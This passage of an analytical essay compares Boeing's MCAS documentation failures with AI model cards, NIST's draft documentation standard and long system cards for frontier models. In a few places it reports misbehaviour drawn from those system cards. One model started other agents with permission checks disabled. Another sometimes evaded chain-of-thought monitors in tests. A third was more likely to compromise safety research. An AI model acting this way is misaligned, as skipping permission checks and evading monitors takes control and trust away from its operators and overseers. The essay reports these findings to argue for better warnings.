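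Based on these tests, Boeing classed an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, two grades below "catastrophic". The rating helped determine how much protection the design needed. In 2012 the engineer who reported the ten-second result had asked colleagues whether pilots who were trained in MCAS, or knew about it, would react quickly enough to justify a rating lower than catastrophic. Boeing then removed MCAS from the training and the manual. It included the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018 but could find no record of sharing any of them with the FAA.

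One Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots that the function and the trained pilot were both "part of the system". If so, the manual was a safety component too, because pilots relied on it to learn what the software could do. An AI developer that relies on human reviewers to catch its model's errors likewise needs to tell them what those errors look like and test whether reviewers notice them during ordinary work.

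The 2013 minutes also weaken the claim that Boeing left MCAS out of the manual for the pilots' benefit, since the team was worried about cost. The committee could not decide whether the later omission was deliberate deception or poor judgement. For a manual writer, the motive matters less than how Boeing decided what to include. Minimalist manuals are meant to start from what readers must do, but Boeing started from a limit on training.

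### What a complete entry would have needed

The choice between a short manual and a complete one was partly false. A pilot did not need the control theory behind MCAS, or even its name. The facts that mattered were that one bad sensor could set it off, that it would start again after the pilot had corrected it, and that only the cutout switches would stop it for good. Boeing's own bulletin contained nearly all of this, and an entry in the original manual could have been as short as this:

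> **WARNING**
> If an angle-of-attack sensor fails, the flight computer can push the nose down repeatedly, even while other alerts are sounding. Each push stops when you trim and can start again 5 seconds after you release the trim switches. You could lose control of the aircraft. Trim the nose up, then set both STAB TRIM CUTOUT switches to CUTOUT and leave them there.

Such an entry might have prevented the Lion Air crash. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report of Indonesia's accident investigators, concluded that the missing information "made it difficult for the flight crew to diagnose problems" (quoted in The Independent). The Ethiopian crash is harder to blame on missing text, because airlines had received the bulletin, the directive and the message about MCAS months earlier.

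Mica Endsley, a human-factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, thinks those documents were too weak to be a fair test. She told the committee that the directive did not explain how MCAS used the sensor, required no training, and listed many signs that did not point clearly to the fault. She is right, but even a pilot who understood all of this would have had to respond correctly within seconds to a failure caused by a single broken sensor, while MCAS kept pushing the nose down.

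That was a design problem. Safety engineers rank warnings below design changes and guards, and the tanker shows that Boeing knew how to build a safer MCAS. The Indonesian investigators also wrote that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA relied on instructions while the software fix was in development. In November 2018, a Boeing official told the American Airlines pilots that the fix might take about six weeks. Fifteen weeks later, the Ethiopian aircraft crashed with the original software still installed.

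### When the software changes

Keeping MCAS in the manual would not have been enough either. In July 2014 Boeing gave Southwest Airlines a training presentation with two slides that described MCAS as a function that worked outside normal flight and moved the trim wheel only a little. This was a reasonable description of the 0.6-degree version, but it would have misled pilots about the 2.5-degree version if Boeing had copied it into the manual and never updated it.

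When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it needed to revisit every document and decision that relied on the old limits, including the decision to leave MCAS out of the manual. The argument for leaving it out was that pilots would almost never encounter it, which became less true when Boeing extended it to lower speeds. The panel of regulators found that Boeing had not updated its certification plans to describe the expansion. After the Lion Air crash, Boeing acknowledged that a table in its hazard assessment still gave the preliminary limits.

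The MAX case shows that configuration management, which matches documents to product versions, also has to cover what a maker has chosen not to document. A maker could keep a list of omitted functions with the reason for each, and check those reasons whenever an engineer changes what the software can do, its inputs or the conditions in which it acts. An AI developer that updates its model after release could use the same kind of list.

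Airlines also have their own manuals. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the Indonesian investigators found that Lion Air had been slow to update its company manuals, which contained inconsistent and incomplete procedures. A correction from Boeing therefore also had to reach the airline's documents before a pilot could rely on it.

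## Model cards from the 2019 proposal to the draft NIST standard

Developers of AI models had no agreed format for documentation before the model card, whereas aviation had established formats for manuals long before Boeing omitted MCAS from one. Nearly all of the most downloaded models now have a model card, and the US agency NIST has drafted a standard for such documents.

### The 2019 proposal

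Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, objected that people choosing a model had no way to learn in advance where it would fail. They presented the paper at a conference in January 2019, so the proposal usually carries that date. One of their examples was commercial face-analysis software, which made more errors on darker-skinned women. The public learned of such faults only after companies had put the systems to use. The researchers wanted every released model to come with a record of one or two pages, much as electronic components come with datasheets. It would have nine sections:

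| Section | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Model details | Who made the model, when, which version and type it is, its licence, and where to send questions |
| Intended use | The main uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Conditions that could change performance, such as groups of people, cameras or lighting |
| Metrics | Which kinds of error the developer measured, and why those |
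| Evaluation data | The test data and the reasons for choosing it |
| Training data | The same for the data the model learned from, as far as the developer can share it |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor, and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms and what the developer did about them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Tests still to do, groups missing from the data, and further advice |

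The most distinctive part of a model card is the breakdown of results by group. A model can be right 95% of the time overall but 99% of the time for one group and only 79% for another a quarter of its size. A single average hides this gap. Separate figures for women and for older people can still hide a model's poor results for older women, so Mitchell and colleagues also asked for results on combinations of groups.

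Two sections of the template come close to the hazard statements in warning standards. The out-of-scope entry borrows from warning labels on food and toys. One of the paper's examples limits a model to black-and-white images and refers the reader to another model for colour, so the reader knows what to avoid and what to do instead. In the ethical considerations section, developers should name who could be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe. ANSI's signal words are based on the same judgements of likelihood and severity. But the template has no single place for all the parts of a hazard statement, and none of its nine sections is for operating steps.

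In their proposal, Mitchell and colleagues describe what seven kinds of reader could gain from a model card: machine-learning practitioners, other model developers, software developers, policymakers, organisations thinking of adopting a model, people who know some machine learning, and people affected by a model's decisions. They don't say whose needs come first when those needs conflict, whereas ISO's plain language standard does so for a taxpayer and a tax agency. In two pages, it is hard to serve both a software developer who wants to know the error rates at different settings and a rejected job applicant who wants to know how to challenge the model's decision.

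### The smile detector

The paper includes a finished card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of faces. Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto built the model in 2018. The card lists light-hearted uses such as adding cartoon smiles to photos, as well as describing pictures to blind people and finding the smiling shots in an album. It rules out detecting emotions because the people who labelled the photos judged how faces looked, not what anyone felt. The card also notes that the data, which is photos of celebrities, has no labels for skin type, a known source of errors.

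The card charts four error rates by age and gender. One of them, the false discovery rate, is the share of faces labelled "smiling" that are not smiling, and it is much higher for older men than for other groups. The researchers explain in the body of the paper, but not in the card, that the model may therefore be a poor choice for a diverse audience and that more training on pictures of older men might help. Someone with only the card would have to know what a false discovery rate is, notice the long bar and work out the consequence alone.

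A technical writer could have put the finding like this:

> This model often labels older men as smiling when they are not. An app that uses it to collect photos of people smiling will include some of older men who aren't. People should be able to check the selection before the app saves it.

The card would still have room for the charts.

Mitchell and colleagues also filled in a card comparing two versions of a tool that scores how toxic an online comment is. The early version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one did much better. The researchers concluded that a developer should update the card with each release, which is the sixth requirement drawn from the manual standards.

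"Model Cards for Model Reporting" (2019) acknowledges that a card's honesty depends on the person who fills it in. It says cards are unlikely to be standardised tightly enough to prevent misleading ones any time soon, and it leaves the study of how different readers interpret them to future work.

### What developers filled in

Hugging Face, a website for sharing and downloading AI models, displays a model's card on its page. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined the site as of October 2022. Of its 74,970 models, 32,111 (43%) had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. They used a program to search each card for keywords that mark the usual sections.

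| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model. Of the sections on use that did exist, only about a quarter gave practical guidance such as installation steps, and only 8.1% described a misuse to avoid. Most of the environmental sections came from software that fills in part of the card automatically. A keyword search can miss a limitation that a developer mentions under an unusual heading, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

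The same team tested whether a good card makes a difference. A Hugging Face employee wrote full cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, taking about 40 minutes over each. In one batch of 16 models, average weekly downloads rose by 29%. In the other batch of 26, they changed no more than in a comparison group, perhaps because the weeks after the new cards were added included Thanksgiving. Downloads also measure only popularity. A better card might rightly persuade some people not to use a model, which would have counted as a failure in this experiment.

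*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) reports that over 60% of the models on Hugging Face have no card and fewer than 15% have a reported accuracy. Cards are more common among popular models. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked at the 500 most downloaded models in January 2026. All but two had a card, and 75.2% had fields specific to safety, but these were often vague. Chae and colleagues give "may generate harmful content" as a typical line, which is too broad for anyone to act on. They want developers to state which tests they ran, which failures they saw and under what conditions the model becomes less safe.

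Chae and colleagues also checked for acceptable use policies, in which a developer lists the uses it forbids. Only 21.2% of the 500 models had one. Alibaba has published such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19.2% of the sample, but the Qwen cards don't mention it. Many developers also release models under standard open-source licences that permit use for any purpose, so a developer can forbid a use in its policy and permit it in its licence. A deployer checking whether a use is allowed may need to read the card, the policy and the licence, and may still find that they conflict.

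Other studies compared what the cards covered:

- **Headings.** Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found 947 different section names, with information on usage appearing under 97 of them. More than 90% of the 100 Hugging Face cards in their sample covered the model's architecture, but only about 60% covered out-of-scope uses. These rates are far above those of Liang and colleagues, probably in part because a passing mention was enough to count.
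- **Completeness.** The researchers behind *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 cards by hand and found significant gaps even in the elements they treated as mandatory. Fuller cards went with better-performing models only weakly, so a long card is poor evidence of a good model.
- **Advice to users.** Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025), in *Model Cards Revisited*, checked ten cards against 43 ethical requirements. Almost all stated an intended use, and fewer discussed limitations. None explained how a person could override the model's output. Only cards that earlier studies had praised advised users on how to reduce risks, and those made up half of this small sample.

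The 97 labels for usage make models harder to compare. Without fixed headings like those on the Drug Facts label, a hospital choosing among five models might have to look for the same facts under five different names.

Popular models seem to have more technical documentation. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared popular and unpopular models among 66,909 on Hugging Face and found that the popular ones had longer cards, more code examples and more links to papers and code. None of the 31 features in the analysis recorded whether a card stated an intended use or a limitation. Chae and colleagues found no link, within their top 500, between a model's downloads and how much its card covered safety and governance. Both results would make sense if people choose models partly for good code examples and seldom for good warnings.

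System cards for the most capable models cover safety in much more detail.

### Whether a non-expert can use a card

These surveys count what developers wrote but can't show whether a reader would understand it, and few researchers have tested that. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) tested it with 20 analysts who used machine learning at work but had no formal training in it. Half rarely or never wrote code. Each analyst read the Hugging Face card of a real model and thought aloud while an interviewer listened.

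The model did sentiment analysis, meaning it judged whether text was positive or negative. After reading the card, almost half the analysts couldn't correctly say what the model did. Four thought it did some general kind of text classification, and one mistook the training data's name for the model's. Three of those who answered correctly said they were unsure. Results differed little between analysts who wrote code and those who didn't.

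Only a little over half of the readers had therefore understood the card's most basic message. HRA Pharma set a target of 90% for each primary message on the Opill label, though the comparison is loose because 20 interviews are too few to measure a rate well. Even if all 20 readers had answered correctly, the lower end of the confidence interval would have been about 83%, and the card would have failed the kind of test the FDA uses. Interviews like these are better for finding out why people misunderstand. Here, much of the confusion arose because the card depended on a second card, which described the older model that developers had adapted to make this one.

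Crisan and colleagues then showed the analysts a card of their own design. It stated the model's task prominently, explained technical terms, flagged results based on too little data and let readers type in sentences to see how the model judged them. Eighteen of the 20 found it easier to read and understand. But every analyst had already spent time on the standard card for the same model, and the interviewer demonstrated the new one, so the study probably overstates the redesign's benefits. Many of the improvements, such as a summary at the top and definitions of terms, would also work on paper.

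The redesign helped less with warnings. One analyst agreed that unintended uses mattered but asked how anyone could identify them. Another read "bias" as a statistical term with no connection to discrimination. Two analysts objected to adding more guidance on ethics and safety because it might make people feel safer than they were.

Some evidence suggests short formats suit people outside the field. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 235 people, including 105 members of the public, compared a short card on the risks and benefits of an AI use with a longer report. On a standard usability questionnaire scored out of 100, developers gave the card 67 and the report 59, while compliance experts gave the card 69 and the report 58. The public preferred the card most strongly. Some participants thought the card was too simple for complex decisions. A usability score measures how easy people find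 a document to use, so a misleadingly simple card could score well.

### The NIST draft

In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft titled *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), numbered NIST AI 300-1. It covers public documents about datasets and about AI models of every type. NIST calls it a "zero draft", a thorough first text that the agency will hand to the committees that make international standards.

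The draft NIST standard uses four words in the same way as the manual standards. "Shall" marks a requirement that a document must meet before anyone can claim that it conforms. "Should" marks advice that a developer can ignore and still conform. "May" gives permission, and "can" states that something is possible. The draft is voluntary and has no regulatory effect, so even "shall" binds only those who choose to claim conformity.

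The draft's advice on quality is good, and all of it is "should". A public document should have eight qualities, three of which match requirements from the manual standards closely:

- **Correctness.** The content should be factual, precise and supported by evidence. NIST warns that errors can expose an organisation to legal trouble.
- **Comprehensibility.** Text for the public should be as plain and concise as feasible, in an order that readers expect.
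- **Freshness.** A document that a developer presents as current should match the latest version of the model. If it includes results from after release, it should show the date of the last update.

The others are informativeness, judiciousness (leaving out what is irrelevant, private or proprietary), interoperability (following shared formats), findability, and maintainability.

In the draft, NIST acknowledges that these qualities conflict. Details that help an honest user may also help an attacker or reveal trade secrets. Long documents can overwhelm readers and are harder to keep current. Documenting throughout development gives better results but takes staff time. NIST suggests separate versions for separate audiences, or a layout that lets people skip what they don't need, and acknowledges that extra versions require more upkeep.

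Manual writers settle the same kind of conflict through audience analysis. The NIST draft advises organisations to settle it according to their context and their own objectives. Those objectives can include serving the audience, which the draft often encourages, but a company could also put secrecy or speed of release first and still follow the advice.

The draft treats reader testing the same way. Developers should take in feedback and user testing from their audiences, but only "to the extent needed to achieve organizational objectives". If talking to readers is difficult, they can rely on surveys, other standards or industry publications instead. A two-person team can't run a study the size of Opill's, but the draft's expectations are no firmer for the largest companies.

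### Templates and profiles

A conforming document has to include every field its template requires. If it contains information that belongs in any of the template's fields, that field has to hold the information or a reference to it. This rule would help with the 97 names for usage, because intended use would always be under "Intended Use".

Organisations can extend a template with a profile, which is a set of extra rules for a particular setting, such as medicine or a certain country. Anyone may write one. A profile can add fields and make an optional field compulsory, but it can't relax the base template. NIST supplies a default profile for general use. For models, the two compare as follows:

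| Field | Base template | Default profile |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying descriptors | Required | Required |
| Intended use | Optional | Recommended |
| Usage rights and restrictions | Optional | Required if outsiders can use the model under specific terms, otherwise recommended |
| Design | Optional | Recommended |
| Training | Optional | Recommended |
| Evaluation | Optional | Recommended |
| Maintenance and monitoring | Optional | Recommended |
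| Governance | Recommended | Recommended |

The base template requires a developer only to identify the model, which lets readers tell whether a given model is the one the document describes. The default profile also requires a short description and a version number for the document itself. It has subfields for limitations, out-of-scope uses and known risks, but none of these is compulsory for a model.

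The default profile requires a risk analysis for a dataset if people have traced publicly documented harm to it or to a similar dataset. For a model with the same history, the profile only recommends one. The draft gives no reason for the difference, which seems backwards, since a hospital is far more likely to use a model than to handle its training data.

Neither version has a field for operating instructions, though developers may add their own fields. Both also cover only the model, which NIST defines as the architecture and the parameters, the numbers that training sets. This excludes filters that check the model's output and the other parts of a finished AI system. NIST explains that documenting whole systems is a less mature practice, and that it has found no principled way to include some components and leave out others. The difficulty is real, but deployers use whole systems, and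 documentation limited to the model can leave out safeguards they rely on.

### A card that conforms

Suppose an invented company, Example Labs, releases a model called Sorter that ranks written messages by urgency. A hospital wants it for messages from patients, and a school wants it for messages that pupils send to a counsellor. The company publishes this card:

> **Identifying descriptors**
> Name: Sorter
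> Version: 2.1
> Developer: Example Labs
> Release date: 3 August 2026

The card conforms to the base template even though it ignores nearly all of NIST's advice on informativeness, because that advice is worded as "should". The hospital can confirm that it has downloaded version 2.1 of Sorter, but it can't learn what Sorter is for, how often it is wrong or what a nurse should do when it is. The card is no more useful to the school.

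Example Labs could add two of the optional fields:

> **Intended use**
> Ranking short texts by urgency.
>
> **Evaluation**
> F1 score of 0.91 on a held-out test set.

This card would do well in most of the surveys of Hugging Face, because it has a use section and a test result. The F1 score combines how many of the urgent messages the model catches with how many of its urgent labels are correct. With 200 urgent messages in the test, a score of 0.91 could come from a model that misses 14 of them and raises about 23 false alarms, or from one that misses 30 and raises about four, and the card doesn't show which. A hospital would much prefer the first model, since a false alarm takes a minute of a nurse's time and a missed message could lead to a patient's death.

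Here is an entry that the hospital and the school could use, with invented figures:

> **Limitations**
> Sorter misses some urgent messages. In a test on patients' messages, it marked 14 of 200 urgent ones as routine. A patient with chest pain could wait days for a reply. Have a nurse read every "routine" message the same day. We have not tested Sorter on messages from children. Do not use it to decide which pupil a counsellor sees first.

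The default profile has a place for this text under intended use. The profile recommends the limitations entry when a developer knows of likely uses that the model is technically unsuited for, and makes the entry for out-of-scope uses optional. Example Labs could omit both paragraphs and still claim conformity to the profile.

### Why NIST left so much optional

According to the draft, NIST made the base templates as flexible as it could because they have to work for every kind of organisation, region and model, from a hobbyist's image classifier to a large language model. Stricter rules belong in profiles, which organisations can change or replace if they find them unsuitable. NIST also wants documentation to be manageable for small developers and to protect trade secrets. Because the standard is voluntary, its effect depends on adoption, and industry groups had told the agency that shared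 formats would save time for both writers and readers.

This reasoning is persuasive for a field such as training data, where a company may have real secrets to protect, but weaker for intended use. A developer whose model has no particular purpose could say so in one line, and even that would warn a hospital that the model was not designed for patients. The EU AI Act is stricter for high-risk systems and sets a mandatory list of contents.

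A better defence of the draft is that compulsory fields invite empty answers. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examines AI bills of materials, machine-readable inventories of what went into a model, and reports that many entries had a description field but few had a meaningful description. A compulsory risk field could likewise be filled with "May generate harmful content". Requiring the field would still help, because omitting it would then be a clear failure, but only a test with readers can show whether its contents are useful.

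Buyers could do some of this work themselves. Anyone claiming conformity has to state whether the claim refers to the base template or to a named profile, so a hospital can tell when a card conforms only to the base template, which guarantees little. A group of hospitals could write a profile that makes intended use, limitations and error rates on patients compulsory and adds a field for the results of reader tests. They could then refuse to buy any model whose card didn't conform to it. Organisations that certify documents could also treat NIST's recommendations as requirements.

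NIST set 16 September 2026 as the deadline for comments on the draft but said later comments might still inform its contributions to standards work. It asked reviewers whether to include examples of filled-in fields, which the July text lacks, and whether "model" should cover more components. NIST plans to publish a final version that reflects the comments and submit it to INCITS/AI, the private-sector committee that represents the United States in ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international subcommittee on AI standards.

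Both bodies would have to take on the project, and the usual negotiations would follow. NIST expects to be one participant among many by then and doesn't plan to maintain its own text. The negotiations could make intended use a required field, or they could weaken the few existing requirements. Any resulting standard would still be voluntary.

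## System cards for the most capable models

NIST left whole AI systems out of its draft, but the companies with the most capable models document theirs in system cards that can run to hundreds of pages. Reading Anthropic's June 2026 card from start to finish would take about six hours.

### How the cards grew

In 2022, Meta used the term "system card" for much shorter documents than today's, which explained to the public, "in a digestible format", how a system such as Instagram's ranking of posts works. Meta warned that one card might not be relevant to every reader in the same way.

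OpenAI's cards were short at first too. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, by Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, lists one page each for GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-3 in 2020, and 60 pages for GPT-4 in 2023. The length has varied since, from 52 pages for o1 in 2024 to five for GPT-5.1 in 2025.

Anthropic's system cards have become much longer. Workroom Productions' *How do LLM Makers Assess their Models?* (2026), an exercise for software testers, counts six pages of assessment in the June 2024 card for Claude 3.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, has 244 pages, including an analysis by a psychologist. The June card for Claude Fable 5 has 319. Workroom Productions tells testers that they can't realistically hope to understand a card in a few minutes, and suggests skimming one for something interesting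 to share.

System cards have grown longer partly because the models can do more. The smile detector in the 2019 proposal did one thing, so two pages could cover it. Anthropic's current models write software, operate computers and help with biology, and the company tests each ability for usefulness and for danger.

### Three recent cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 also covers Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with looser safeguards and which only vetted people and organisations can use directly. The longest part, at 49 pages, assesses alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer intends. Another 40 pages report scores in coding, science and office work. Catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons get 31 pages, and the model's own welfare gets 27, including interviews about how it sees its circumstances. The remaining chapters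 cover hacking, harmful requests and how the model behaves as an agent, carrying out tasks with other software. The section on permitted uses and support is less than a page long. The November card for Fable 5.2 has much the same parts, judging by the section list in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) opens with the seven points the company considers most important. The first is that Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The fifth is that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and that in adversarial tests it sometimes evaded the monitors that read this text.

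Google splits its documentation between the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which covers risks and safeguards, and a model card. The card belongs to a series that Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page describes as "simple, structured overviews". Dragan and Popa (2026) give a short account in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on Google's blog.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon report |
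|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1 September 2026 | 3 September 2026 | October 2026 |
| Length | About 210 pages | A web page of about 250,000 characters | More than 92 pages |
| Reading time | About 4½ hours | Just under 3 hours | At least 2 hours |
| Shorter version | Four-page summary | Seven-point overview | Model card and blog post |

The reading times are rough estimates based on six characters per word and 240 words a minute, a normal pace for adults reading prose. Tables of test results take longer to read.

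Anthropic's introduction and OpenAI's overview don't name an intended reader. Google's shorter cards come closest. In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google DeepMind says it hopes that more information about training data and intended uses will help developers who build on the model.

An ordinary user looking for advice would mostly find links. Anthropic's single page on the subject points to its Usage Policy and its support site. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) refers readers to an earlier model's card for known limitations and acceptable uses. OpenAI's passage on safeguards for teenagers mentions tools that let parents manage their children's use of ChatGPT but doesn't explain where to find them.

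### One card against the six requirements

The Fable 5.1 card does best on the last of the six requirements, that the document match the product version, and it is more careful about this than most product manuals. It is dated and covers one named release, and Anthropic states throughout which of the two configurations each test used.

It does less well on plain language. The summary explains some terms, for instance that "CB-1" means the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. But Anthropic also writes there that an evaluation "appears saturated". A specialist will know this means the test is now so easy that it can't measure differences between models, but a company lawyer deciding whether to buy the model probably won't.

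None of the headings in the contents list covers how to operate the model. The Usage Policy gives rules that users must obey, not the failures they should expect. The closest thing to instructions in Anthropic's recent cards is a passage in the Fable 5 card that would fit easily in a manual's troubleshooting chapter. It explains what happens when a safeguard blocks a request (Anthropic, 2026). In the company's apps, an older model answers and the user sees which one it was. Developers who call the model from their own software get a refusal with a reason and can set up a fallback themselves.

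The contents list includes no test of the card on readers, but it does include a review of the alignment assessment by Claude itself.

Anthropic describes many hazards, though rarely in the form that warning standards ask for. It reports, for example, that Mythos 5.1 sometimes started other agents "with permission checks disabled" during use inside the company. This and similar workarounds appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs that Anthropic monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task. These are the right facts for a researcher who wants to know whether the model has aims of its own. An administrator at a company that uses the model would need something else:

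> When the model works as an agent, it can start other agents that skip your permission checks. They could change or delete files you meant to protect. Run the model under an account that cannot reach those files.

The low rate doesn't justify leaving this out, because a company that generates 50,000 outputs a day could see up to five such events daily if its use resembles Anthropic's.

### From a guessing rate to a warning

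Anthropic also reports that on factual questions without access to sources, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. OpenAI has tended to report wrong answers in terms of improvement over earlier models. Khuu and colleagues broke the GPT-5 card into 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed meant to satisfy. One is that GPT-5 should invent fewer facts than earlier models, and at least five others are also comparisons with earlier models. Researchers can use these comparisons to see whether models are improving, but users can't work out from them how many answers to distrust.

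Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently, reported in autumn 2026 how often models give a wrong answer when they don't have the right one. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, at its maximum effort setting, did so on 59% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

These percentages are easy to misread. The 59% is a share of the questions Astra didn't get right, so it doesn't mean that 59% of Astra's answers are wrong. To get a number that a user could apply, a writer also needs the share answered correctly. Suppose both models get 60 questions in 100 right. The other 40 are then the ones at stake:

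| Out of 100 questions | GPT-6.2 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers (assumed) | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 40 × 0.59 = 23.6 | 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 |
| Remainder, mostly refusals to guess | 16.4 | 38.4 |

Astra would give about 24 wrong answers and Argon about two. Of the questions each model tried to answer, Astra would get about 28% wrong and Argon under 3%. These results depend heavily on the assumed number of right answers. If both models got 90 questions right, Astra would give about six wrong answers and Argon fewer than one. The models' true shares of right answers also differ, and a model that guesses more will get some extra answers right by luck.

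On the 60% assumption, a warning about Astra for the general public might read:

> **This model guesses when it lacks the answer.**
> It gives wrong answers to about 24 out of 100 hard factual questions. Check important facts in another source before you act on them.

This is better than "may produce inaccurate information" because it names the hazard, gives a rate and recommends something a person can do. But it doesn't state a consequence or include a signal word, and a writer who knows only the model can't supply either. ANSI's method starts from the worst credible injury, which depends on what the model is used for. That injury is death when a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a baby, but there is none when someone is settling an argument about football.

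The rate is uncertain for the same reason. The firm's questions are hard, but people also ask chatbots many easy ones. If Astra gets a user's questions right 95% of the time, about three answers in 100 will be wrong. The writer also can't tell whether "check another source" is practical. Checking one date takes a minute, but a paralegal with 200 case citations may not check them.

A deployer knows these things. Suppose a care home gives its staff an assistant built on Astra. Its manager could finish the warning:

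> **WARNING**
> The assistant can give a wrong dose. A wrong dose can kill a resident. Take every dose from the resident's medicine chart.

Writing out the full warning also exposes a design problem. If staff must always take the dose from the chart, they gain nothing by asking the assistant, so the care home should have the assistant refuse questions about doses. The manager would still need the guessing rate, and the developer is the obvious source.

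### The case for cards as evidence

It may be unfair to judge a system card as a manual. On this view, the cards are evidence that experts, regulators and critics can use to hold a company to account, and advice for users belongs in help pages. Other industries also separate evidence from instructions for users. The FDA's memorandum on Opill covers study designs and disputed data, and it isn't printed on the box. Pilots don't read the hazard assessment for their aircraft. A card limited to what chatbot users need would leave out most of the information safety researchers need.

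Anthropic publishes test results under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of commitments about catastrophic risk. Its Risk Reports cover the overall risk from all its models, and each system card covers what one new model changes. Outside critics have pushed for more detail in model documentation. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, despite its promises at the 2024 Seoul summit on AI safety. When Google later published one, Kevin Bankson, an AI governance expert, called it meagre, according to Fortune. Critics also complained that Meta's card for Llama 4 was too short.

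Experts use what the companies publish. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared that card with four earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google. Simula's reviewers highlighted a test by the UK's AI safety institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. Anthropic had reported the result, but the reviewers thought the headline above it was too reassuring. They also criticised a safeguard that lowered the model's performance on some advanced tasks without users being explicitly told. According to the card's change log, Anthropic had by 11 June replaced what appears to be the same safeguard with one that switches to an older model.

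A long system card can give outside readers enough detail to dispute a developer's judgements, which a two-page card would hardly do. Mowshowitz, a commentator who reviews most major cards, used the Mythos 5.2 card to dispute Anthropic's decision that the threshold for automating research had not been met, one of the company's main judgements. He cited an estimate by the evaluation group METR that AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research by a factor of about 1.9. He agreed that the model had not crossed the company's higher threshold for biological weapons, but asked what biology score would have counted as too high.

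This is a strong defence of the cards' length, technical vocabulary and space given to rare disasters. But if the cards are evidence, they should be good evidence, and the record is mixed. Simula found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's best results because the results depend on internal testing tools, very large computing budgets or settings that the company doesn't offer to the public. It said this is common across the industry. Khuu and colleagues found that 29 of the 74 claims in the GPT-5 card concerned chemical and biological weapons, while on emotional dependence OpenAI described research it intended to do.

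The defence also assumes that the help pages give users the guidance they need. Google Cloud, which sells access to Google's models, lists their limitations in its product documentation and encourages customers to set safety thresholds that suit their business, which is useful to a deployer with engineers. Anthropic's launch page, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), leads with achievements, speed and price. At Seoul, Google had promised to publish appropriate and inappropriate uses along with risk assessments, so the developers' own commitments go beyond providing evidence for experts.

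In the older industries, someone has to add relevant findings from the evidence to the instructions. HRA Pharma did this when it added advice on missed tablets to the Opill pack, and Boeing failed to do it with MCAS. An AI developer could keep a list of the findings in each card that affect users, noting which help page covers each one or why it was left out. Critics could then check the help pages as closely as they now check the cards.

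### What California and New York ask for

California law requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish some of the information found in system cards. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer that releases such a model must publish a report with the release date, the languages and forms of output it supports, its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and a way to contact the company. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and outside evaluators' role in them. The report can be a system card or a model card.

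This list probably explains some of the plainer sentences in the Fable 5.1 card, such as "Claude outputs text only" and the line referring readers to the support page. Anthropic names the California law in the same part of the card. The developer of a general-purpose model can meet the requirement on intended uses in a few words.

The more demanding part of SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A wrong dose in a care home falls far below that threshold. Developers were already concentrating on extreme risks before SB 53, so the law didn't create the imbalance in the cards, but it doesn't correct it either. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Company lawyers therefore have more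 reason to check the chapters on catastrophic risk than the rest of the card.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, closely follows the California framework and is due to take effect in January 2027. The main difference is that developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. Neither state requires developers to provide operating instructions or to test the document on readers.

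### Versions for other readers

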